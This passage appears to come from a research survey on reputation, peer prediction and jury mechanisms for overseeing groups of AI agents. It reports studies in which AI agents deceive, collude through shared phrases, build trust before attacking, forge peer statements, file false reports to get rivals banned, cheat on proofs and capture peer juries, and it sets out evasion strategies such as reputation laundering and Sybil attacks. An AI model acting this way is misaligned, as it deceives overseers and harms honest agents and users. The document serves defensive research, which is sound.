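An answer earns 1.39 points, using natural logarithms, if reading it raises the probability of the other answer from 10% to 40%, and loses 0.69 if the probability falls from 10% to 5%. The expert does not have to decide which answer is correct.

In the main training test, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 0.135 billion parameters. It worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

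Weak experts also did surprisingly well at detecting deception. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer worsens a weak expert's predictions more because a weak expert depends on what it reads, while a capable one can predict much of an answer unaided.

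Peer prediction's advantage over a direct judge disappears with larger experts. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 for peer prediction and −0.02 for a direct judge of the same size. With 7 billion parameters, it was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.24 for the judge. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so an operator still needs some checked outcomes. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

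The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future work. They tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants kept their advantage when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

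Those tests varied the number of deceptive participants, not whether they had a secret key. Colluders could put the same unusual phrase in their answers, changing it for each question. An expert that had read one colluder's answer would then probably find the other's easier to predict, whether or not either answer was true.

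## Reputation-weighted votes among AI agents

In several recent designs for groups of AI agents, an agent's vote counts for more if its earlier votes matched the group's decisions. This rule is simpler than peer prediction. In one simulation it worked better than giving every agent an equal vote, but hiding the votes until everyone had voted made a bigger difference. As with Hedge, an agent can gain influence honestly and then use it for an attack.

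### Voting on entries in a shared knowledge base

In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designed rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and edit together, somewhat like Wikipedia. A new entry goes in if no agent objects within a few hours. If one does object, reviewers can discuss the entry and then vote to accept or reject it, or abstain.

Each agent has two counts, α and β, which both start at 1. A vote that matches the final decision adds one to α, and a vote against the decision adds one to β. The agent's own entries count too, depending on whether the group accepts or rejects them. Its reputation is

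r = α / (α + β).

An agent that matched eight of its first ten decisions has a reputation of 9/12, or 0.75. The numerator and denominator shrink over time by the same proportion, which leaves the reputation unchanged but lets new results change it faster. With Johnson's settings, a record holds the equivalent of only about a dozen recent outcomes.

The protocol also runs EigenTrust on the agents' history of agreeing with one another in reviews, starting from a seed of agents that administrators endorse. An agent's weight is

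w = γr + (1 − γ)t,

where t is its EigenTrust score and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. As published, this formula gives EigenTrust little influence, because the t scores of all agents add up to one. Among 100 agents the average t is 0.01, while every agent's r starts at 0.5. An operator who wanted EigenTrust to matter would have to rescale it.

Every weight stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. Newcomers start at the minimum weight and cannot review entries until they have taken part often enough. Johnson admits that a Sybil attack can get around both limits, because they apply to identities rather than to the people behind them.

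Reputations help determine the decisions that raise or lower them, so the protocol contains a trust loop, though a weaker one than log-odds weights would create. In the example of three good evaluators and four clones, the clones would have a reputation near 1 and the better evaluators about 0.56. The clones' share of the weight would rise from 57% to 70%, compared with 96% under log-odds weights, but they would still decide every verdict. Johnson argues that honest agents will gain reputation if they initially hold most of the weight, and concedes that the argument is circular. The strongest correction comes when a dispute overturns an accepted entry, because everyone who approved it then loses reputation. However, other agents' votes also settle these disputes.

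### A simulation with 100 programmed agents

For the main test, Johnson simulated 100 agents that each followed one of seven programmed behaviours, with no language model involved. Honest agents voted according to an entry's true quality, lazy ones approved everything, and sycophants agreed with whichever voter had the highest reputation. The remaining agents malfunctioned, manipulated votes, used the rules to their advantage, or built up trust and then exploited it. In the milder setting, 40% of agents were honest and 10% were malicious, and in the harsher one, 25% were honest and 20% were malicious.

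Five reviewers voted on each of 1,000 entries, half of which were good. Precision is the share of accepted entries that were good, averaged here over 30 runs.

| Rules | Precision, milder setting | Precision, harsher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| One high-reputation agent decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
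| Full protocol without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Full protocol without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |

Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points in the milder setting and 6.9 in the harsher one. Hiding the votes, which the protocol does by commit-reveal or by having a coordinator withhold them, added 8.2 and 8.6 points. With visible votes, the full protocol did worse than a plain majority vote in both settings. Sycophants can then use reputation to decide whom to copy, and their copied votes add to the influence of an agent that already has a large weight.

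The size of this effect depends on Johnson's choice to make 10% of the agents sycophants and program them to copy. Tests on real models are needed to find out how often they copy, since the simulation shows only how much damage copying could do.

Other parts of the protocol contributed little. Discussion before the vote made no significant difference, although the simulation represented it only as a boost to the participants' accuracy. Penalties for misconduct were never applied. Removing a cap on how much reputation agents could accumulate raised precision by about one point but concentrated reputation in fewer agents.

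In the harsher setting, 75% of the agents were not honest, but most of them were not working together. Lazy and malfunctioning agents make different mistakes, and a sycophant votes correctly whenever the most reputable voter does. Seventy-five agents with a common plan would be a much harder test. Johnson leaves a full analysis of attacks, including combined attacks and opponents that adapt to the defences, to a later paper.

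Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 Community Notes, the comments that users of X attach to misleading posts. The protocol matched the programme's final decisions on 98.9% of notes, and majority vote matched them on 99.1%. The protocol matched three more decisions than majority vote on the 198 notes with 5 to 15 ratings, but about seven fewer on the 222 notes with more than 200. Community Notes bases its decisions on users' ratings, so this comparison measures agreement with another voting system, not accuracy.

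### How three agents can outvote seven

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that use an earned reputation to attack a multi-agent debate. In such a debate, several agents answer the same question and may revise their answers after reading one another's. A voting rule then picks the final answer. In the paper's example, the agents must find the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records give (3, 1). The wrong answer wins if each malicious agent has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one.

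Whether three agents can get that far ahead depends on how steeply weight rises with accuracy. Suppose the malicious agents were right on 90% of past questions and the honest ones on 70%. Under log-odds weighting, the three malicious agents have a total weight of 6.6 and the seven honest agents 5.9, so the attack succeeds. If each agent's weight is its accuracy, as in Johnson's reputation score, the totals are 2.7 and 4.9, and the attack fails. Log-odds weighting makes the best use of skilled agents while they stay honest, but gives them the most power if they become malicious.

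Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks. Three depend on coordination within a single question:

- The malicious agents all submit the same random wrong answer.
- They search for the wrong answer that should do the most damage.
- They submit differently worded answers that support the same wrong conclusion.

In two more attacks, malicious agents start by behaving well. In the on-off attack, they do so for 30 tasks and then attack on every task. In the adaptive attack, only some of them later attack at any one time. The remaining two attacks make one small change to an honest answer, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or changing "less than" to "at most" in a program.

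### Checking the current answer before using the record

A conventional reputation system lowers an agent's weight only after it has done damage. MiniRep examines each answer before the vote and keeps this evidence separate from the agent's history:

1. Score the quality of each answer. The score combines the answer's agreement with the others and the opinion of a verifier, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that the researchers trained to recognise correct answers.
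2. Look for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions or a false claim that other agents agree. Block the most suspicious answers, up to 30% of the total, along with any that contain no readable answer.
3. Adjust each agent's historical weight to reflect its current answer.
4. Limit the combined weight of agents that run the same model, choose seven of the ten agents, and combine their answers.
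5. Once the result is final, update every agent's record.

The adjustment in step 3 is

current weight = historical weight × e^(3(q − m) − 8r),

where q is the quality of the answer, m is the median quality and r is a risk score between 0 and 1. Blocking an answer raises r to at least 0.9 and multiplies the weight by a further 0.01. The agent then keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its historical weight, however good its record. The records also react faster to bad work than to good. An agent's recent-quality score moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one.

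This approach could stop an agent that behaves perfectly until the one occasion that matters, which neither Hedge nor the Influence Limiter can do. But it works only if the verifier or the other agents recognise the bad answer at the time. If the verifier could do this reliably, the operator would have much less need for track records.

For a group of m agents on the same model, of which the strongest has weight p, the limit in step 4 is

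p × (1 + 0.15(√m − 1)).

Three equal clones together count as 1.11 agents, four as 1.15 and a hundred as 2.35. In the panel with four clones and three better evaluators, this limit would cut the clones' combined log-odds weight from 1.62 to 0.47, enough to restore the panel's accuracy to 89.6%.

The operator has to know which agents run the same model, and Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry provides this information. Their tests treated Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Flash as three unrelated groups, although all three belong to one developer's model family. A registry would also need a rule for slightly altered models. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that a developer could change 1% of a model's parameters and release it under a new name to escape a bad reputation. The same method could split one large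 clone group into many small ones.

### Where MiniRep's lead comes from

Zhang and colleagues tested panels of ten agents, three of them malicious. The agents were drawn from seven models, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. They worked on 100 tasks from each of three collections: competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labelling the emotions in a text (GoEmotions). Combining four mixes of strong and weak models, four choices of malicious agents and seven attacks gave 112 attack conditions per collection.

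They compared MiniRep with seven other rules, three of which appear below. Beta reputation is the α and β score that Johnson uses. The figures are average percentages of correct final answers.

| Rule | MATH, no attack | MATH, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked | Emotions, no attack | Emotions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.3 | 43.8 | 79.5 | 51.8 | 18.5 | 10.7 |
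| Beta reputation | 55.3 | 54.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 21.5 | 19.6 |
| Adapted EigenTrust | 56.0 | 42.0 | 76.5 | 77.9 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| MiniRep | 66.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 21.8 | 21.2 |

Majority vote dropped most on programming, by almost 28 points, even though seven of the ten agents were honest. The rule for choosing a program favors programs that share the same structure. Honest agents rarely write identical programs, so a few wrong programs that match each other can probably win.

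MiniRep's clearest success was on MATH, where it beat all seven other rules in 84 of the 112 attacked conditions. Its lead on programming was negligible. On a score that gives partial credit for emotion labels, Beta reputation did better than MiniRep under attack (34.9 against 33.9). MiniRep had no advantage on MATH when all ten agents ran weaker models, scoring 35.7% to Beta reputation's 36.0%.

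MiniRep's lead on MATH seems to come mostly from choosing better among honest answers. Better resistance to attacks doesn't explain it, because MiniRep was already 7.5 points ahead of the next best rule when nobody attacked. Attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points on average and Beta reputation's by only 0.9, so MiniRep's lead over Beta reputation shrank from 11.5 points to 7.6.

The verifier is the most likely reason. All the reputation rules received the verifier's scores after each task, but only MiniRep used them before choosing an answer. Zhang and colleagues did not test MiniRep without the verifier, without the reputation records or without the clone limit, so the contribution of each part is unknown. If a vote weighted only by the verifier's current scores did as well as MiniRep, the reputation records would be adding nothing.

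Simple records with a short memory also worked well against agents that earned a good reputation and then abused it. In one set of programming tests, the three malicious agents ran the top-ranked models and used the on-off attack. Majority vote's score fell from 83% to 45%, and that of TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, fell from 77% to 51%. With a running average of each agent's recent quality, the score fell only from 79% to 77%. MiniRep scored 81%, slightly higher than without an attack.

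MiniRep's detector flagged only about 35% of the malicious answers on MATH and about 10% on programming, so the quality scores probably contributed more to MiniRep's performance. The verifier did work against the two small-change attacks, which the researchers had left out of the training data. MiniRep scored 61.0% and 62.4% against them on MATH.

Some of the conditions favoured MiniRep. The detector can flag at most 30% of agents, which was also the share of malicious ones, and a real operator would not know that number. None of the attackers tried to fool the verifier, and the main tests used only the agents' first answers, so the agents never debated. The adapted EigenTrust is also a poor substitute for the original. It has no trusted seed, and the agents don't rate one another, so all its scores come from the same verifier.

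### A collusion test that can flag honest models

*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an open network in which models run by strangers answer a question and then compare one another's answers in pairs. Each model's comparisons are weighted by its reputation. A model gains reputation when its comparisons agree with the final ranking and when its own answer wins. Since its comparisons also help determine that ranking, reputation can reinforce itself here too. To join, a model must pass test questions with known answers.

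On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, a network of 35 models reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. Reputation weights account for little of this gain. When Larin and colleagues removed them, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, or about three questions.

The network looks for collusion by recording how often model i supports model j:

c_ij = rounds in which i ranks j in the top half / rounds in which both take part.

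If i ranked the N models in a round at random and left itself out, c_ij would average N / (2(N − 1)), slightly more than half. The network treats a pair as suspicious when c_ij exceeds a threshold τ, typically 1.2 times this average. It then multiplies j's weight in relation to i by e^(−λ(c_ij − τ)), where λ is typically between 10 and 20.

With 35 models, the random average is 51.5% and the threshold is 61.8%. If i honestly ranks an excellent model j in the top half 90% of the time, the penalty removes 94% of j's weight, even with λ = 10. This happens because the baseline assumes random rankings, but rankings are random only when the models cannot tell good answers from bad ones. In a network that works well, the strongest models should regularly exceed the threshold.

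A better baseline would be how often the other models rank j in the top half. This would avoid flagging a model that everyone ranks highly, but it could still flag models that merely think alike. Goel and colleagues found that AI evaluators favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. About half of the 35 models in the GPQA test were copies of GPT-OSS 120B, so they may well have preferred one another's answers without coordinating. Idowu and colleagues list telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem for multi-agent systems.

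Colluders can avoid the penalty by supporting each other in only 60% of rounds and saving that support for the rounds that matter. The formula also doesn't check whether support is mutual, so a hostile model could make a rival look like a colluder by always ranking it highly.

Larin and colleagues report simulations in which an attacker with two or more identities cannot profit if λ is above 10 and joining is expensive enough. However, their formula for the attacker's income applies the penalty without the threshold. Under that formula, two honest strangers who ranked at random would each lose more than 99% of their income. The simulations therefore don't show that the actual rule would make an attack unprofitable without penalizing honest participants.

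### What judges do when they see other verdicts

Johnson's sycophants were programmed to copy. Tests with real language models confirm that other agents' views can change a judge's verdict, though not always in the same direction.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, six AI judges rated identical answers from 1 to 5, with and without seeing the views of six named "people" on the same question. Seeing these views changed the ratings. It made the peers' effect on answer quality look larger with some judges and smaller with others, so an operator can't correct for it with a single adjustment. Peers also influenced the agents that wrote the answers, and wrong peers misled them much more than correct peers helped.

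The judges were often unsure when they could not see the correct answer. They gave known-correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they could see it. An unsure judge has some reason to consider other opinions, and an attacker can exploit this by inventing them.

*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) tested this kind of forgery on seven models that judged which of two answers better described an image. Each judge first looked at the image and answered a question about the detail on which the answers disagreed. It then saw a statement from another panel member before giving its final verdict.

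On the larger of two datasets, judges reversed 23.6% of their initially correct verdicts in response to genuine but mistaken statements. They reversed 35.4% in response to false statements that another model wrote to order and Shu presented as a panel member's. The reversal rate for these forgeries ranged from 17.1% to 47.9% across the seven judges. Because the forgeries were short, confident and designed to mislead, the comparison shows that a deliberate lie does more harm than a typical honest mistake, but it does not show that forgery in itself affects judges.

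Whom a statement was attributed to did not seem to affect the judges' verdicts. When Shu quoted a judge's own earlier statement back to it and changed only the label, from its own to a peer's, the share of overturned verdicts moved by 0.17 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Removing names or reputations from the quotes would therefore probably not stop judges from following them.

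Genuine statements from other judges brought little benefit to weigh against this risk. They raised accuracy by an estimated 1.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.66 to 2.78), so the true effect could be zero.

Shu's defence relies on statements the judges made before seeing anyone else's. The panel compares each quote with the majority of the other judges' blind statements. If the two disagree, it discards the quote and uses the judge's original verdict instead. This blocked 84.9% of the false forgeries and reduced the net accuracy loss they caused from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5. It also discarded 4.9% of the genuine correct statements.

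The defence works only if a majority of the panel interprets the image correctly. If most of the judges make the same mistake, the panel will accept a forgery that repeats it and reject a true statement. Shared mistakes may be common, because 61.5% of the errors that Shu classified came from judges that also chose wrongly without the image. These judges may have relied on what the wording made plausible, and other models could easily do the same.

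Blind votes also have to come early enough. Johnson's protocol hides the votes but allows reviewers to discuss the entry first, so a sycophant could infer a leading agent's vote from its arguments. The protocol has an option for reviewers to form their own opinions before reading anyone else's. If an operator wants both discussion and independent votes, it is safer to collect a hidden vote first and keep it to compare with the final one. Like Bittensor's commit-reveal, this won't stop colluders who agreed on a verdict beforehand, nor will it make similar models independent.

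## AI agents that report and judge each other: false reports and captured juries

An agent that competes with the agents it judges has an extra reason to lie. If AI agents can report rule-breakers, as users can on many online platforms, an agent may invent a violation to get a rival banned. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated such platforms and found that misaligned agents filed false reports without being trained or told to. Giving an agent's reports less weight after each false one limited the damage, but only because a separate model could usually tell true reports from false ones.

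The agents in those simulations could accuse one another but had no part in deciding the outcome. In a Google DeepMind experiment from December 2026, agents also sat on the juries, and a coalition of about half the agents could take control of the juries.

### Three competitions with half the agents misaligned

In the first of Ye and Steinhardt's three environments, agents write social media posts to advertise products, and 64 simulated users each vote for the post they like best. In the second, two chatbots answer the same request, and five simulated users choose between the replies. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake. Each can take up to 100 fish per round from a stock that starts at 3,000 and partly regrows. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery collapses and no agent earns anything more.

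The agents receive rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. The rules forbid, for example, deceptive product claims, impersonation and dishonest catch figures. A run lasts 15 rounds, with up to 64 agents in the first two environments and up to 20 on the lake. In each round an agent can report as many others as it likes, giving a reason each time. If the platform removes an agent, that agent earns nothing for the rest of the run. The others learn that it is gone, but not who reported it.

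Half the agents in every run were good and half were bad. In some runs, the bad agents were copies of an open model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure computer code. The training data was unrelated to advertising, fishing or filing reports, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The good agents were copies of the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code, so fine-tuning alone could not explain a difference between the two groups. In other runs, the bad agents were models given hostile prompts, which ranged in harshness from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

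### False reports without any training to make them

Ye and Steinhardt began with the simplest rule: any report immediately removed the agent it named. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the platforms' rules far more often than the good ones did, and in the advertising and chatbot competitions, a much larger share of their reports were also false. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they were using a report to get rid of a competitor, which no good agent did. As a result, the platform lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

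On the lake, the same bad agents mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign that the agents report strategically. An advertiser benefits when any rival disappears, even a well-behaved one, while a fisher benefits most when the platform removes overfishers, who really are breaking the rules. Accurate reporting is also easier on the lake because every agent can see what the others caught. But this visibility can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the mildest hostile prompt filed so many false reports on the lake that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

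Copies of GPT-OSS-120B with the same fine-tuning behaved similarly, filing mostly false reports in the first two environments and mostly accurate ones on the lake. Doubling the misaligned training data from 10,000 to 20,000 samples produced more false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference, perhaps because lying helps in a competition of any size or because these models weren't sophisticated enough to adjust.

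### Five ways to act on a report

The researchers kept the reports and the punishment the same and changed only how the platform decides whom to punish. They compared five rules:

1. **Naive.** Remove every agent that anyone reports.
2. **Checked.** Before acting, have a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, read the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. Remove the accused only if this verifier is sure that it broke a rule.
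3. **Backfire.** Do the same, but if the verifier rejects the report, remove the reporter.
4. **RepVote.** Keep a reputation for every reporter, and check an accused agent only when the reports against it carry enough weight.
5. **EscRepVote.** Do the same, but make each false report cost the reporter more than the one before.

Under Checked, an agent can keep filing false reports. If the verifier upholds 5% of false reports, an agent that falsely reports the same rival in each of 15 rounds has a 54% chance of getting it removed, assuming the verifier's mistakes are independent across rounds. The platform also has to run a check for every attempt. Backfire stops repeat attempts, but it punishes one honest mistake as severely as repeated lying.

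RepVote calculates reputation in nearly the same way as Johnson's knowledge base. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, the agent's reputation is

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. When it reports someone, the platform adds its reputation to the accused's suspicion score and runs a check once that score reaches 2/3, so a newcomer can trigger a check alone. If the verifier rejects the newcomer's first report, its reputation drops to 1/2, and its next report leads to a check only if another report supports it.

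An agent's reputation affects whether the platform checks its reports, but not what the verifier decides. Reputation depends on the verifier's rulings, not on agreement with other agents, so a group of liars cannot raise one another's reputations just by making the same accusation. In this respect RepVote resembles the recommender systems that score raters against checked outcomes, but it uses the verifier's ruling in place of the outcome.

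### Reputation laundering and how escalating penalties limit it

An agent can still offset its false reports with valid ones. Under RepVote, an agent that files two valid reports for every false one keeps a reputation of exactly 2/3 indefinitely, and the platform continues to check each of its accusations. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. On a platform where half the agents break the rules, there are usually plenty of real violations to report.

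The obvious remedy is to count each false report several times. If it counts three times, a newcomer's first false report lowers its reputation to 2/6, or 1/3, and an agent needs six valid reports to make up for each lie. This makes laundering more expensive but doesn't end it. Suppose half of an agent's reports are false. As its record grows, the starting values of 2 and 3 stop mattering, and its reputation settles at

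0.5 / (0.5 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.25.

The agent's valid and false reports accumulate at the same rate, so their ratio never changes. The agent is no worse off after a thousand false reports than after a hundred, and three of its reports together are still enough to trigger a check.

EscRepVote removes this plateau by making the penalty grow. The first false report counts 3 times, the second 6 times, the third 9 times and so on, which gives

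r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3f(f + 1)/2).

The last term grows with the square of f, while v grows only in proportion to the number of reports. The agent that lies half the time has a reputation of 0.07 after 20 reports and below 0.01 after 200. Reputation keeps falling for any agent that lies at a constant rate, however low.

A patient attacker would instead lie less and less often, so that its reputation never drops below 2/3. To tell f lies this way, it needs 3f(f + 1) valid reports, so twice as many lies take about four times as many valid reports. With N reports in all, it can tell roughly √(N/3) lies. Under the other two formulas, the number of lies grows in direct proportion to N.

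| Total reports by one agent | False reports count once | False reports count three times | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 14 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 142 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 1,428 | 57 |

The same formula penalizes honest agents that file reports over a long period, because it counts mistakes and lies alike. Suppose the verifier rejects one in 20 of an honest agent's reports. The agent's reputation falls below 2/3 at the sixth rejection, after 120 reports, and is only 0.20 after 1,000. Runs of 15 rounds are too short for this to matter much. A permanent platform would probably have to let old rejections expire, which would allow a slow form of laundering to return.

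A second gap is that a discredited agent could repair its record by joining complaints about obvious offenders, because every reporter that contributes to a check gains credit if the verifier upholds the complaint. DSybil avoids this problem by giving no credit for help that was not needed.

### How well the rules worked

Ye and Steinhardt compared the share of noncompliant agents that each rule removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. On their summary score, a rule that does no better than removing agents at random gets 1, and better rules score higher. The table gives the scores for the fine-tuned bad agents and for those with the harshest prompt.

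| Rule | Advertising, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Advertising, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
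| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, including six that the table leaves out. Backfire came first in five, more than any other rule, but had the worst score of all, 0.72. Backfire works very well when bad agents lie constantly, since each rejected report exposes a liar. When they lie less, it removes too many good agents for honest mistakes or for the verifier's errors. In the advertising competition with the mildest hostile prompt, Backfire and EscRepVote ended up removing the same share of rule-breakers, but Backfire removed about twice as many compliant agents.

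EscRepVote never removes an agent for lying. A liar loses its influence as a reporter but stays on the platform until another agent reports it for breaking a rule, so bad agents took longer to remove in some runs. Backfire is better for an operator who expects open abuse, but EscRepVote is safer for one who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

Reputation also reduced the amount of checking in most cases, because the platform could ignore many reports from agents known to lie. EscRepVote's verifier used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than Checked's in 8 of the 12 combinations. Its token use ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's.

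Each score is an average over eight random seeds, and many of the gaps between rules are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test with four seeds, Ye and Steinhardt varied how steeply the penalty escalates, using multipliers of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A multiplier of 3 was best in six of the nine combinations tested. For chatbots with the mildest prompt, the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64, and the researchers attribute isolated peaks like the 6.61 to luck. EscRepVote's consistency across the 12 combinations is therefore better evidence than its lead in any one of them.

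### What the verifier has to get right

All four improved rules depend on the verifier. When it wrongly upholds a false report, an innocent agent loses its place and, under the reputation rules, the false reporter gains credit for a valid report. An attacker that discovers which accusations fool the verifier could therefore build a good reputation by filing false reports. The verifier also reads the reporter's stated reason, which gives the attacker a direct way to influence it. Shu's forged statements misled much larger models in the same way. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the verifier.

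The labels used to measure success have errors too. A larger model, GPT-5 mini, decided afterwards which agents had broken a rule, and a more expensive judge agreed with its labels for about 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5 mini missed violations more often than it wrongly flagged compliant agents, so some removals counted as wrongful were probably deserved. Early removal could also distort the figures, since a bad agent removed in the first round because of a false report may not have broken a rule yet and would count as compliant.

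The square-root limit applies to one agent with one identity. If an attacker can register new agents, each starts with a reputation of 2/3, and a hundred of them can trigger a hundred checks on innocent rivals without filing any valid reports. If the verifier wrongly upholds 5% of these false reports, about five rivals lose their places. This Sybil attack could not occur in the simulations because their populations were fixed. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis also leaves out agents that coordinate their reports, though in the simulations a few bad agents did use private messages to threaten a competitor or recruit others to report one.

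### When the accused agents' peers form the jury

A platform could have other agents decide each case instead of using a separate verifier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes Google DeepMind research in which a swarm of 100 agents worked on mathematical problems without such an arrangement. Some agents began to cheat, and others tried to counter them.

A later DeepMind paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, gave agents the means to act against cheats. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers simulated 100 agents, most of them running Google's Gemini 4 models, on 71 mathematical conjectures written in the computer-checkable language Lean. They ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions. Without governance, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, and these accumulated in the agents'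 shared library. With governance, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof in the tests, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

This result is much cleaner than any that Ye and Steinhardt's rules achieved. That may be partly because a disputed proof gives a jury firmer evidence than a disputed advertisement does. However, EconoTimes reports that a dishonest coalition with a share of around 50% could take over the peer juries and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and juries of designated "police" resisted takeover better.

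Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations were also bad, and EscRepVote still scored well above chance. These bad agents mostly acted alone, and they could not outvote anyone because the verifier was not one of the agents. When agents judge as well as accuse, a coalition with a larger share of the population has more votes.

### How a coalition's share turns into verdicts

A simple calculation suggests why half is the danger point. Suppose a platform draws each jury at random from a large population, coalition members always vote together, and everyone else votes correctly. The table shows how often the coalition has enough votes to convict an innocent agent.

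| Coalition's share of agents | Jury of 5, majority convicts | Jury of 11, majority convicts | Jury of 5, four votes convict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 34% |

Larger juries help if most agents are honest but make matters worse if most are dishonest. Requiring four votes out of five to convict protects innocent agents whatever the coalition's size, but it also protects guilty ones, because two coalition members are enough to block a conviction. A coalition with 40% of the agents would have at least two seats on 66% of juries.

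Captured juries can also make later juries easier to capture, because each honest agent they expel raises the coalition's share of the population from which the next jury is drawn. This trust loop works through membership instead of weights. If the two sides bring equally many cases against each other, the coalition tends to shrink when it starts below half of the population and to grow when it starts above half. With majority juries of five, that tipping point drops to about 44% if the coalition brings twice as many cases as its opponents. A reputation rule like EscRepVote could limit how many cases the coalition brings, but only if someone outside the coalition decides which of its reports were false.

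### Choosing who sits on the jury

Keeping a coalition's members off the jury prevents this, no matter how many agents the coalition has. But a designated jury, like EigenTrust's trusted seed, is vulnerable to a few corrupt or mistaken members. An operator would therefore need to check the jurors, for example with disguised test cases.

Choosing jurors by their records as reporters would be risky, because an attacker that files valid reports to repair its reputation would also earn a seat on the jury. Even an honest record of valid reports is weak evidence of good judgement, since spotting an obvious offender is easier than deciding a close case. Direct competitors of the accused are a poor choice whatever their records, at least in markets like the advertising competition, where every removal helps the remaining rivals.

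The mix of models also matters, because copies of one model may coordinate without a plan. *More than Independent* (2026) tested this with a four-question quiz in which each copy's private notes contained only some of the answers. Across five models, the average rate of collusion rose from 17% with two copies to 56% with 128. For groups of up to 16 copies, predictions based on the behaviour of pairs, assuming each copy acted independently, had a median error of two percentage points. Most models colluded more than predicted in groups of 64 and 128, where copies responded to what many others had already written.

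Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average of the two models' separate rates. The copies converged on titles that seemed obvious to them, and because each model found different titles obvious, the group split into two communities. A platform could therefore limit how many jurors run the same model, much as MiniRep limits the combined weight of clones, and prevent jurors from seeing one another's messages before they vote. Neither precaution would stop an owner who enters agents built on several models and tells them all how to vote.

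## Reputation in open markets for AI agents: ERC-8004 and Anduin

Limiting how many jurors run the same model requires someone to know which model each agent runs, and in an open market nobody does. Anyone can register agents, buy services and leave ratings, and one person can do all three under many names.

ERC-8004 is a public standard for open markets for AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. The standard lets anyone rate anyone, and a June 2026 study linked most reviewers on three blockchains to suspected Sybil groups, which are sets of accounts controlled by one party. Other designs, such as Anduin, ignore the number of raters and limit how much trust can pass from honest participants to an attacker's accounts. This makes fake raters much less useful, but it gives little information about whether an evaluator's verdicts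 are right.

### Who can register and who can rate

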